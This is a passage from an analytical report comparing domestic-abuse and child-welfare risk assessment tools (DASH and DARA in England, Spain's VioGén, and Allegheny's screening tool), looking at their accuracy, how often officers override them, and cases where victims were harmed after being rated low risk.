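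Some of the variation starts with the interview. Research in Practice's *Policing, Child Protection and Domestic Violence and Abuse (DVA)* summarises a 2023 study in which some officers avoided uncomfortable questions, made up their own, and lowered the grade when they felt the case did not need an assessment. Inspectors had earlier found forces downgrading cases to "suppress demand".

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, reviewed DASH in 2015. It found that officers used the form inconsistently and that the form needed to focus more on coercive control, in which one partner dominates the other through isolation, monitoring and threats. In 2022 the College introduced the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA) for frontline officers to use instead. DARA has 18 questions, and the College says that officers cannot add up the answers to get a score. They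 still choose between the three grades by judgement. According to the College's *Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour*, officers' agreement with an expert rose by 38 per cent in the pilot. That is encouraging, but the expert could also be wrong, and a better test would be what happened to the victims afterwards. More than half of forces still use DASH, according to a BBC freedom of information request cited in Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers ‘snapshot’ of risks*.

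### What happened in the following year

Grogger and colleagues (2020) used records of about 165,000 domestic abuse calls to Greater Manchester Police, all involving heterosexual couples or former couples. They counted a repeat attack if, within a year, the same two people had another reported incident involving violence with injury or a sexual offence. This happened after 11.8 per cent of calls.

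The study tested predictions on 16,203 of the calls, of which 1,917 led to a repeat attack. Officers had graded 1,702 of those as standard or medium risk, so their sensitivity was about 11 per cent. They had graded 1,380 calls as high risk, and 215 of these led to a repeat attack. A random pick of 1,380 calls would have caught about 163. The officers' AUC was 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. As in the invented example, a rule that flagged nobody would have been right more often than the officers, at 88.2 per cent of the time against 82.3.

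The comparison is slightly unfair to the officers. They use DASH to judge the risk of serious harm, but the outcome includes assaults that left only a black eye or a graze. The most serious category, grievous bodily harm, accounted for about 1 per cent of cases, which the researchers considered too few to predict. They also combined the standard and medium grades, which removed any distinction officers had made between the two.

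The researchers then trained random forests on the other calls. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each built from a different sample of the data. One forest used the DASH answers and the officer's grade, another used two years of police records on the couple, and a third used both. The researchers set the models to treat one missed attack as being as bad as ten false alarms, but did not claim that this was the right ratio. The table shows the results for the 16,203 test calls. The numbers of calls flagged by each model were calculated from the published error rates.

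| Prediction based on | Calls flagged | Attacks missed | Flags followed by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's grade | 1,380 | 1,702 | 16% |
| Model using DASH answers and grade | about 8,200 | 634 | about 16% |
| Model using police records | about 7,300 | 587 | about 18% |
| Model using both | about 7,000 | 561 | about 19% |

Most of the fall in missed attacks comes from flagging far more calls. The model using police records flagged about 45 per cent of calls and caught 69 per cent of the attacks. That is clearly better than chance, but no police force could give intensive protection to 45 per cent of callers. When the researchers limited the DASH model to flagging as many calls as the officers had, about 11 per cent of the calls it left unflagged led to an attack, compared with 11.5 per cent for the officers, or roughly 70 fewer missed attacks out of 1,917. The model using police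 records did better than the DASH model, but its advantage over the officers was still much smaller than in the table.

A September 2025 policy brief from the Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics says that machine learning could identify up to 1,234 repeat attacks that the DASH questionnaire missed. The brief recommends a second check to remove false alarms, but does not say how many more people police would have to flag.

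### Correcting for what the police did

These figures have the flaw described earlier for all risk records. When help prevents the predicted harm, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) developed a correction for this in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*. Even with the correction, officers' predictions were poor, and in some cases worse than chance.

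Grogger's (2024) slides from an earlier stage of the research, *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, describe how the correction worked then. The data covered about 154,000 incidents in Greater Manchester between 2014 and 2019, and the analysis of individual officers included only those with at least 100 cases. The researchers used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how much an intervention changed the outcome in each case by comparing similar cases with and without it. They then estimated which couples would have had another attack without police intervention. With this correction, officers had more correct warnings and fewer false alarms, but their estimated skill was still fairly low.

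Police action can change what happens after an emergency call. In *Deterrence or Backlash?*, Amaral, Dahl and colleagues (2026) studied more than 124,000 emergency calls in the West Midlands and estimated that an arrest cut further domestic violence calls by 51 per cent over the following year. They could separate the effect of arrest from the seriousness of the case because officers were assigned to calls almost at random and some arrest more readily than others.

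The help that follows a high DASH grade seems to reduce violence much less than charging the suspect does. In *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Black, Grogger and colleagues (2023) found that charges substantially reduced violent reoffending but that the risk assessment process had no discernible effect. According to Grogger's slides, charges reduced it by 5 percentage points, about 40 per cent of the usual rate, and risk assessment by 0.7 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. It is therefore unlikely that officers' predictions looked poor only because specialist services prevented the attacks they had predicted.

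Both the correction and the estimate of no effect assume that the data contain everything relevant that influenced the officers' decisions. If officers sent help to women in more danger than the records show, the help would look less effective than it was. The 2026 paper gives some reason to worry about this, since it finds that skilled officers use information not in the questionnaire. Police records may capture some of that information, but probably not all.

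### The answers that misled officers

Grogger and colleagues (2026) report several kinds of evidence that the officers' inaccurate predictions reflected mistakes and not just another aim, such as avoiding blame. The officers used information in ways consistent with overreaction, representativeness bias (relying too much on features that seem typical of dangerous cases), sorting cases into categories, and selective attention.

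In the 2024 slides, Grogger and his co-authors measured some of these errors by comparing how much each "yes" answer raised the chance of a high grade with how much it raised the chance of another attack, holding the other information constant. An injury to the victim raised the chance of a high grade by 8.4 percentage points more than it raised the chance of another attack. The gap was 9.2 points for threats to the children and 11.5 points for threats to kill the victim.

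Officers also gave weight to uncommon features, such as strangulation or the use of a weapon. The perpetrator had a problem with alcohol or drugs in nearly 40 per cent of incidents, and this predicted further violence, but it had no effect on officers' grades. As a result, many women at risk received no protection.

What counts as "overreaction" here depends on what the officer is trying to prevent. A threat to kill may add little to the chance of another assault within a year, but an officer might reasonably give it more weight because the possible harm is so much worse. The researchers measured only the chance of an attack, not its severity.

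The questionnaire made the officers' task harder. Almost every "yes" answer raised the grade, as anyone reading the form would expect, but for 13 of the questions a "yes" went with a lower risk of attack once the other answers were taken into account. In the 2020 analysis, one of these questions was whether the victim was very frightened. Fear on its own went with a higher risk, so this finding does not refute MARAM's rule that a woman's high rating of her own danger determines the risk level. But an officer who adds fear to everything else the victim has reported may be counting the same danger twice.

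In the model built on DASH answers, a blank for the strangulation question predicted further violence better than either "yes" or "no". The answer may be blank because the officer didn't ask or the victim didn't want to say. In the invented Melbourne case, the worker first entered "not known" for strangulation, and a model might have learned to treat that as a warning.

In the 2026 paper, higher-skill officers used information from outside the questionnaire to improve their predictions, whereas lower-skill officers used it in ways that made theirs worse. This complicates the usual defence of human judgement, that a person can notice things the form leaves out, because all of the officers could do that but only some could tell which things mattered.

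### Predicting who will kill

Repeat violence is fairly common, but killings are so rare that even a much better judge would struggle to predict them. Troy McEwan and three colleagues at Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne followed the people in nearly 40,000 Victoria Police family violence reports for 12 months (*Can we predict domestic homicide?*, Police Professional, 2026). Fifty-five cases involved a killing or an attack that could have been fatal. They tested the best-known risk factors for homicide, alone and in combination, and each was wrong more than 99 per cent of the time.

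Much of this follows from arithmetic. Police had recorded mental health problems for the perpetrator in about 13,500 cases. Even if all 55 fatal or near-fatal attacks had come from that group, the rate would have been about 0.4 per cent (55 ÷ 13,500). The hypothetical tool from the first section would have caught 44 of the 55 but also raised about 4,000 false alarms.

People with these risk factors were about as dangerous as average, which the rarity of killings does not explain. A factor can be wrong 99 per cent of the time and still pick out people who are ten times as dangerous as average. Police had recorded earlier threats of serious harm or death by 7,337 people, and 0.16 per cent of them went on to kill or nearly kill someone, compared with about 0.14 per cent across all the reports. For the 12,123 people with a record of jealous and controlling behaviour, the rate was 0.13 per cent,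 so that record did not help police predict who would kill.

Earlier research had found that women killed by a partner were more likely than other abused women to have experienced threats, stalking and strangulation. The two findings may be compatible, because police do not record every threat and may have prevented some deaths by acting on the ones they did record. The estimates are also uncertain because they come from only 55 cases. McEwan and her colleagues argue that these behaviours should lead to treatment for the perpetrator and support for the victim because they are harmful in themselves, but that services should stop treating them as a sign that a killing is likely.

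This problem affects any system that claims to predict homicide, whether it relies on a practitioner or a model. It also affects the highest levels of a framework like MARAM, which depend partly on high-risk factors. Almost everyone rated "serious" will survive the year, though the rating can still be a sound reason to act immediately.

### Better questions and better training

The least disruptive response to poor judgement would be to improve the questionnaire. DASH does badly even compared with similar tools. Grogger and colleagues cite a review in which most other questionnaires for partner violence had average AUCs between 0.58 and 0.67. A shorter list may also help. *Predicting repeat domestic violence* (2019) found that a 37-item tool used by police in the Australian Capital Territory was a weak predictor of further reports within six months. A version with only the 10 individually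 predictive items did much better. The study covered 350 cases, so the short version needs testing elsewhere.

Police could also stop asking victims for information that is already in police records. Grogger and colleagues mention research in which victims were asked whether the perpetrator had been in trouble with the police, and about half of the "no" answers were wrong. A computer could look that up, leaving the officer more time for questions that only the victim can answer. DARA's open questions are meant to bring out coercive control, which the Manchester models did not try to predict. A fair comparison of the two would therefore have to measure more than repeat assaults.

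Grogger is sceptical about training. He points out that radiologists train for at least eight years, yet an algorithm outperformed almost two-thirds of them at reading chest X-rays. Recruits to London's Metropolitan Police spend 16 weeks in the classroom, covering every part of the job. But he also notes that few officers could remember any training in risk assessment, and that they rarely got feedback on their predictions. No officer in the 2020 data had handled more than 282 calls. It is therefore too early to conclude that officers cannot learn. A force could cheaply send each officer a yearly list of what happened in the cases they graded, then check whether their grades improved. The difference between higher-skill and lower-skill officers suggests that the skill can be learned, unless it reflects talent that training cannot supply.

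### A model in support or in charge

The College of Policing does not believe that existing AI models can yet replace the first interview or "wholly replace professional judgement-based assessment", although models have the potential to inform decisions about risk. In August 2025 the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces across the UK, set out this position in *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025). Neither body appears to have changed its position since. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Jess Phillips, who had told the BBC that DASH "doesn't work", promised a review of all the risk tools available to police. In her answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Gender Based Violence* (2025), she assigned the review to the new National Centre for Violence Against Women and Girls and Public Protection and did not mention AI.

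The College's two claims need different evidence. The interview added little to prediction. Giving the model DASH answers as well as police records reduced the number of missed attacks only from 587 to 561. But officers also need the interview to investigate the crime and make a safety plan for that night, which a model using old records cannot do. The claim about judgement is harder to defend. The College stresses officers' training and experience, but the Manchester officers' grades were barely more accurate than random ones. The word "wholly" in the College's statement does allow for a model to do part of the work.

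In 2020 Grogger and colleagues suggested running the model first, when the call comes in. Calls for which it predicted no further violence would get low priority. For the others, the call handler would ask more questions, and a more discriminating tool would then separate real dangers from false alarms. This second tool does not yet exist. They tried using the DASH answers for it, but that model predicted hardly any attacks.

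Putting the model first would also give it more control than its accuracy justifies. It predicts violence over the next year, but the call handler has to decide how quickly to send a car. About 44 per cent of the calls were the first from that couple, so the model had no history of the two together to use. It counts attacks by either partner, so a high score does not show which one needs protecting. If a service used the score only to raise a call's priority, a mistake would waste officers' time but would not leave anyone waiting.

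Officers would still need a rule for when to override the score. Grogger and colleagues endorse the criminologist Richard Berk's rule that people should override a model only because of information it does not have, such as a credible new threat. The 2026 findings suggest that this rule is not enough, because lower-skill officers made their predictions worse by using information from outside the questionnaire. A force could require officers to record the reason for each override and later compare the results to learn whose overrides to trust and which reasons were good.

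Replacing the officer's grade with a model's would probably improve the predictions. Grogger favours algorithms for this reason, and the evidence from Manchester supports him on accuracy. But his best models reached an AUC of only about 0.64, and better predictions might not prevent much violence. In the Manchester data, the help that followed a high grade had no measurable effect on serious reoffending, and the researchers found no group of victims for whom it worked noticeably better. If that is right, using a model to direct the same help to different women would not make them safer. Charging suspects did reduce violence, more in some cases than in others, so a model might be more useful for helping police identify the cases where prosecution would reduce violence most.

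## VioGén: Spain's risk score for victims of gender violence

Spain's Interior Ministry (Ministerio del Interior) launched VioGén in 2007. After a woman reports her partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form and the software uses a formula to calculate the level of risk that he will attack her again. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, describes it as the largest system of its kind by number of cases. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments, covering over 831,500 women. It operates everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The Basque police have their own tool, which rates about half of the most severe cases as low risk, according to *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022).

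### From the interview to the score

The current rules are in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025). An officer interviews the woman and then completes a form called the VPR, which she never fills in herself. Officers should check her account against other sources, such as the man, witnesses and relatives, and finish the assessment before she leaves the station. They mark each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "not known". They can redo the form as they learn more, for up to 72 hours, until the case goes to court.

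The software adds up the weights of the indicators that are present:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the indicator is present and 0 if it is not, and w is its weight. The ministry has not published the current weights, but Eticas reports that the developers of an earlier version, VPR4.0, based them on how strongly each indicator was associated with a new attack. They then doubled the weights of most of the 13 indicators they considered critical for homicide, which include death threats, the use of a weapon and the woman's belief that her attacker might kill her. The highest possible score was about 77. Scores up to 9.4 counted as "no apreciado" (no risk detected), up to 21.9 as low, up to 34.7 as medium, up to 45.3 as high, and above 45.3 as extreme.

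The developers chose these cut-offs partly to match the number of cases at each level to the resources police had for protection. They also wanted to miss few cases at the lowest level and to place most serious cases at medium or above. Eticas slightly overstates the role of resources when it concludes that the system gives out only as many "extreme" scores as the police can afford. The cut-offs do not change as cases come in, and the share of active cases at medium or above rose from about 6 per cent in 2015 to 13 per cent in 2021. Still, a woman who is told that her risk is low has no way of knowing that police budgets influenced the cut-off.

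A 2019 update brought the form to 35 indicators and added a second calculation, the H-scale, which estimates the risk of homicide. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) explains that a high result on this scale can raise the woman's risk level automatically. A high result can also mark the case as one "of special relevance", which alerts the judge and prosecutor.

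Officers can raise the risk level the software assigns, but they cannot lower it. They can raise it only if they find signs of danger that the form's indicators do not cover, which is close to Berk's rule for overriding a model.

### What each level sets in motion

The ministry's protocol sets compulsory measures for each risk level. The table lists the main measures that each level adds to those above it.

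| Level | For the woman | For the man | Next assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | Request to hand in any licensed weapons | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional surveillance of her home, workplace and children's school; an escort to court if she may be in danger | Regular checks that he is obeying court orders | Within 30 days |
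| High | Discussion of a move to relatives or a refuge if police have not found him | Frequent random surveillance; request for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent police protection until the threat is no longer imminent | Intensive monitoring of his movements | Within 72 hours |

For most women, the step from low to medium risk matters most. The protocol describes much of the help for women at low risk as what any other citizen would receive, but at medium risk the police must start watching the woman's home. Only 0.02 per cent of active cases, or about 14 women, were rated extreme risk in 2021.

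Officers first rescore the case on a second form, the VPER, after a court has ruled on protective measures. If the VPR showed medium risk or above, they do this within 15 days of it. They then rescore at the intervals in the table. A new complaint or a breached court order requires a new VPR. In cases of special relevance at medium or high risk, officers must wait at least seven days before the first rescoring, so that a woman does not lose protection at a critical time because her score has dropped suddenly.

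VioGén and Victoria's MARAM both have a rule that can raise the risk level but not lower it. Under MARAM, a woman's risk is rated high if she rates her own danger as high. VioGén treats her fear as one of many weighted answers, and only the officer can raise the level above the one the total score gives.

The one-way rule prevents the downgrading that inspectors found in some English forces, but officers still have a reason not to raise a level. Moving a woman from low to medium risk commits the police to surveillance they may not have the staff to provide. If an officer cannot arrange the required measures, the protocol requires the officer to tell someone with the authority to assign more resources and to record the problem in the system.

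### The developers' figures

To validate VPR4.0, the developers followed 3,907 women who had reported violence between late September and 1 December 2015, and recorded new attacks until the end of April 2016. They built the model on 60 per cent of the cases and tested it on the rest. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2017 study by the same team with AUCs between 0.658 and 0.8, modest to good. The Manchester officers scored 0.515, but that study covered different couples over a longer period and used a different definition of a repeat attack.

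Eticas reports more impressive figures for the H-scale: a sensitivity of 84 per cent, a specificity of 60 per cent, an AUC of 0.80 and a positive predictive value of 19 per cent. The last figure means that nearly one flag in five preceded a killing, which would be a large improvement on anything that McEwan and her colleagues found in Victoria. Given the sensitivity and specificity, it is possible only if homicides made up about a tenth of the cases in the study. In practice, partners or former partners have killed about 0.03 per cent of the women assessed since 2007. At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the scale would flag roughly 40 per cent of all women assessed, and about one flag in 1,600 would precede a killing.

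Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised the project from the beginning, told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén should be judged on repeat assaults, because killings are so rare. The Interior Ministry gave the New York Times figures on repeat harm for a 2024 investigation. About 8 per cent of women rated "no apreciado" and 14 per cent of those rated low had reported further harm. The rate was higher at the higher risk level, as it should be, but one in seven is a lot of women to send home with phone numbers and advice. The ministry gave no matching figures for the levels above low, where police protection should in any case have prevented some attacks.

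The ministry's main evidence for VioGén is a fall in repeat attacks since 2007, from 40 per cent of gender violence cases to about 15 per cent, according to government figures. The ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that the system has helped to reduce violence. It may well have helped, but the courts, the law and women's willingness to report also changed over those years. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared similar tools and considers VioGén among the best available, told the Times that its effectiveness remains unclear.

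Researchers cited by Eticas consider a control group impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons. VioGén's fixed cut-offs allow a comparison without one. A woman who scores just below the cut-off for medium risk has nearly the same assessed risk as one who scores just above it, but only the second gets surveillance. If surveillance works, women just above the cut-off should suffer fewer new attacks than women just below it. The comparison would be less reliable if officers raised some women's risk levels, though not by much if they seldom do so. The ministry has the data for this test, and most of the published studies are by people who helped to build VioGén or who work for the ministry or the police.

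### The audit from outside

Eticas approached the ministry in 2018 and later offered a free, confidential audit, but never got access to the data. It therefore worked from outside, with the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of survivors. Together they interviewed 31 women whom police had assessed with VioGén, and seven lawyers answered a survey. Eticas also analysed judicial records on 126 women who had gone to the police before their partners or former partners killed them between 2009 and 2019.

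More than 80 per cent of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. Many women answer it soon after an assault, while still in shock, and one interviewee had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. About a third of the interviewees never learned their risk level. Women who join a survivors' network may differ from others who go to the police, and Eticas says that its interview findings cannot be generalised. Their accounts still matter for accuracy, because a formula cannot correct answers from someone too distressed to remember. The same answers would also impair an officer's judgement.

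The statistical part of the audit is weaker. The judicial records did not contain risk scores, so Eticas treated a woman as missed by the system if she had no protection order, although judges decide on those orders. By this measure, 48 of 100 women with children had received protection, compared with 6 of 21 women without children. The data cannot establish Eticas's conclusion that women without children systematically received lower risk scores, because they contain no scores, and with only 21 women in one group the gap could be due to chance.

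In the same records, 73 per cent of the women killed in the areas VioGén covers had never reported the man who killed them to the police, so no improvement to the form used at police stations would have helped them.

### Why officers keep the score

The best-known figure in the Eticas audit, that officers kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases, comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Eticas infers from it that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight. The form has been revised at least once since the study, but officials gave the Times about the same figure in 2024.

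A high acceptance rate could reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, or it could mean that officers agree with the software. In 2021, 87 per cent of active cases were in the bottom two levels, so an officer who rated almost everyone as low risk without seeing the score would often have agreed with it. Under the one-way rule, officers must also keep a level that they think is too high, and those cases count as acceptance. The 5 per cent of cases in which officers do not accept the score is not negligible, because only 13 per cent of active cases are at medium or above.

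Lack of time would produce the same pattern. In 2024 police were following 101,962 cases, 22.3 per cent more than a year earlier, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. A police union told the Times that in some places a single officer works with more than 100 victims. Eticas mentions research suggesting that officers relied on the automatic result even more when the pandemic increased their workload. Either a shortage of time or automation bias could explain this, since people under pressure have less chance to question what a screen shows them. Some officers may also keep a score they disagree with because raising it would create work their unit cannot do.

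The ministry could test which explanation is right. Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggested to the Times that people should state their own decision before they see the machine's. Officers could do this in a few thousand cases. If their risk levels matched the software's 95 per cent of the time, acceptance would mostly be agreement. If they matched only 70 per cent of the time, but officers then usually switched to the software's level, the score would be influencing their decisions. Records of later attacks could show whether switching made their assessments more accurate.

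Other comparisons would test the remaining explanations. Trainers could give officers invented case files with a score that is plainly too low and count how many notice. Analysts could check whether the same officers raise the risk level less often on busy shifts and more often when another unit has to provide the protection. Nobody appears to have published such results.

Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, argues that a recommendation can become a decision even if the officer is formally free to change it. One reason is anchoring, in which people judge later information against the first value they see. An officer who has seen "low" may interpret the rest of the woman's account in that light. Another reason is standardisation. The risk level comes with protective measures already attached, so an officer who changes it has to depart from the routine and find grounds for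 doing so. She adds that officers and judges cannot easily challenge a result if they do not know how the software reached it.

Her article is a legal analysis and contains no new test of how officers behave. She takes the 95 per cent figure as evidence of anchoring, but the figure alone cannot establish that. Her point about standardisation is stronger, because it follows from the protocol. The ministry writes that the officer makes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, but an officer who believes a level is too high cannot lower it, so VioGén's level stands.

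Judges also receive the result, in a report that lists the indicators and the risk level. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to police near Seville after her husband punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. He stabbed her to death about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020) states that an assessment is meant to help professionals decide and does not prove the facts a woman reports. A low risk level does not disprove those facts either, but a judge who sees only the level may treat it as if it did.

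### Deaths after a low score

On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband smashed a shoe rack in a flat outside Madrid and beat her with one of the pieces while their four children were at home. She told police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer answered VioGén's 35 questions, the system rated her risk as low, and the police accepted that rating. She went home with no further protection, and her husband left custody the next day.

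A few days later a court granted her a restraining order. Family and friends told the Times that her husband largely ignored it, moved to a flat less than 500 metres away and continued to threaten her. Her brother-in-law said he asked her public lawyer for help and was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Seven weeks after the assessment, her husband stabbed her to death and then killed himself. She was 32 and was due in court the next day to file for divorce.

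The police have not released her assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officer entered wrong answers or the formula gave the right answers too little weight. A police report noted that the victim was tired and wanted to finish the interview and go home. Neighbours told the Times that nobody had interviewed them. Nobody had spoken to staff at her children's school either, though they had seen signs of trouble. The rules at the time already called for a new assessment after any new incident, and that assessment could have taken account of the threats if the police knew about them.

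A single death can expose failures like these and show what people do with a low score, but not how often the tool is wrong or what an officer without VioGén would have decided that night. Even with a good tool, some women at low risk will die, because most women are at that level and low risk is not zero. A single rescue does not show how accurate the tool is either. AlgorithmWatch recounts a case from Seville in which VioGén had rated a man as high risk and he was wearing an electronic wristband. Police saw its signal moving fast towards the victim's home and arrived just in time to stop him suffocating her.

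A higher score does not guarantee safety. Lina, who was killed in 2025, had been scored at medium.

By 2024, partners or former partners had killed 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The ministry would not disclose their scores, but the Times found scores for 98 of the women in judicial reports, and 55 of those scores were negligible or low. Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 of 247, which includes women whose scores are unknown and would make the tool's record look much better than it was in the 98 known cases.

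More than half of those 98 women were therefore in the levels with the least protection. But those levels contained well over 80 per cent of all women in recent years, so women at medium or above were several times as likely to be killed as the rest, even though they had more protection. The score does separate women by danger, but it places many of those who are later killed below medium. The ministry objects that some killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, or that a different partner committed them. Both are fair reasons not to count a death as a failed prediction, and publishing the scores and dates for all 247 women would let others check how many deaths these reasons explain.

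### VioGén 2

The government announced an overhaul in January 2025. Officials called it a long-planned update, but it followed the Times investigation and other criticism (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The new platform, VioGén 2, had been running since October 2024 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025), and the new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025.

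The most visible change is that the software can no longer return "no apreciado", the level assigned to 45 per cent of active cases in 2021. The Ministerio del Interior explains that the label did not match later events, since some of these women suffered serious attacks. The new lowest level, "low", is meant to describe the average woman among known victims rather than in the general population. This label is more accurate, but whether it makes anyone safer depends on what police do for women rated "low", and the compulsory measures at that level are limited. If a judge refuses a woman an order because of a "low" score, she is no better off than if the old form had returned "no apreciado".

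Police must also enter more information, which officials expect to improve the predictions. Under the protocol, officers should interview the woman in private, let her talk without interruption and avoid yes-or-no questions where they can, although they must still reduce her answers to "yes", "no" or "not known" on the form. They must tell her her risk level and which indicators affected it most. This addresses one of the complaints in the Eticas interviews and gives her a chance to correct a mistake.

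Cases recently rated medium risk or higher, or classed as being of special relevance, now go through at least three months of supervision before police can close them in the ordinary way. Sanz Gallardo interprets the reform as an attempt to restore officers' judgement. The interview guidance supports that interpretation, but the software still sets the starting risk level and officers cannot lower it. Better information from interviews may improve the software's assessments as much as it improves officers' judgement.

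In 2024 officials told the Times that they were exploring the use of AI to draw on more data sources and let VioGén learn on its own. The 2025 protocol states that the current system contains no machine learning and does not adjust its own criteria. The ministry has concentrated on connecting more services. In May 2025 it signed an agreement to bring in regional services from Andalusia (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Resolución de 3 de junio de 2025, de la Secretaría General Técnica*, 2025), and in January 2026 it signed one for Extremadura (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y la Comunidad Autónoma*, 2026). These links could supply facts that a woman leaves out at the police station.

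VioGén has attracted interest abroad, and the Ministerio del Interior lists visits by the British Home Office and, in May 2026, by a committee of the UK Parliament. No one, including the ministry, appears to have published an evaluation of VioGén 2's accuracy. The ministry has set up a committee to analyse the circumstances of each killing. Such reviews can reveal missed interviews and rescorings, but to tell whether the formula needs changing, someone would also have to look at the women who gave the same answers and came to no harm.

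## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) calculates risk from records that public agencies already hold, whereas VioGén depends on answers that a police officer collects in an interview. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the AFST since August 2016 to help decide which reports about children to investigate. The county's Department of Human Services describes it on its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page as the first tool of its kind in child welfare.

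The tool applies only to discretionary reports, which the county may either investigate or close. Most of these concern neglect. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse as the statute defines it. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 93,650 reports, of which 85 per cent were discretionary. The nurse's report in the invented case would probably be discretionary too, since the father attacked the boy's mother and not the boy.

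### From the county's files to a score

A call screener takes the report, looks up everyone named in it and reads the county's records on them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the county's data warehouse links 21 sources, including child protection files, publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment, and jail bookings. The screener then runs the tool, which covers the children, their parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrator. The tool does not use race as an input.

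The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, choosing from about 800 pieces of information (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The second version, introduced in late 2018, stopped using public assistance records and added birth records (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, 2022). The county has used the third and current version since July 2019.

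For each child, the model estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The tool converts this chance into a score from 1 to 20. In the first version, each score covered a twentieth of the children in the data. That version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and showed the higher of the two scores. The county dropped the second prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The county's web page now describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is broader than what the model predicts.

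For each report, the screener sees only the score of the highest-scoring child, so a family with five children has more chances of a high score than a family with one. Rittenhouse and her co-authors mention that reports involving Black children tend to list more children, so showing only the highest score could widen the racial gap in scores even though the model does not use race. *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union's audit of the tool, examines how such design choices can work as policy decisions.

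Only the screener and the supervisor see the score, so it cannot directly influence an investigator's or caseworker's decision to remove a child. A high score can still lead to a removal by prompting an investigation.

### The rules at each end of the scale

The county's 2024 review sets out the latest published rules:

| Score and ages | What the screener sees | Default decision | Who can depart from it |
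|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20, with at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Investigate | A supervisor, who must approve closing the report |
| 1–12, with every child aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Close the report | A supervisor; investigating needs no special approval |
| Any other combination | The number | None | The screener recommends and the supervisor decides |

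The county used to call the top category "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could always override it. The county introduced the low-risk rule in November 2018, at first only for scores below 10 where every child was over 11, and widened it to its present form in October 2019.

If each number still covers about a twentieth of children, the "low risk" label, which applies to scores of 1 to 12, includes the bottom 60 per cent and doesn't distinguish a 1 from a 12. The boy in the invented case is seven, old enough for the low-risk rule. If his family had little history with the county, the software would probably default to closing the nurse's report, whatever the father did that night. The screener would have to notice the hand on the throat and recommend an investigation anyway.

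### Which families the county investigated

Before 2016, screeners could look up the same records but had no tool for weighing them. The county later calculated that screeners had investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. It measured risk using the model's own scores, so these figures show where screeners disagreed with the model, and some of those disagreements may have been justified.

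Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, two researchers at Stanford University, evaluated the tool for the county. Their first evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), compared about 31,000 children reported before the launch with about 34,000 reported after it. They counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a closed report as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time.

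By these measures, investigations became more accurate, although part of the gain faded. It faded faster for Black children than for white children. Decisions to close reports may have become slightly less accurate, mainly for children aged four to six. The county had just stopped requiring a home visit for that age group, so the tool may not have been responsible. The evaluators found no significant change in consistency between screeners, but they could compare only 11 of them.

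The second evaluation covered about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021, again comparing them with children reported before the launch. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2023 summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, reports that the chance of an investigation rose by 2 percentage points overall. It fell for children with low scores and rose substantially for those with high scores. Over the next six months, new reports about the children became less common, but new reports in the abuse cases that the county must always investigate became more common. Removals after an investigation fell, but by less in the abuse cases, where the change could have been due to chance.

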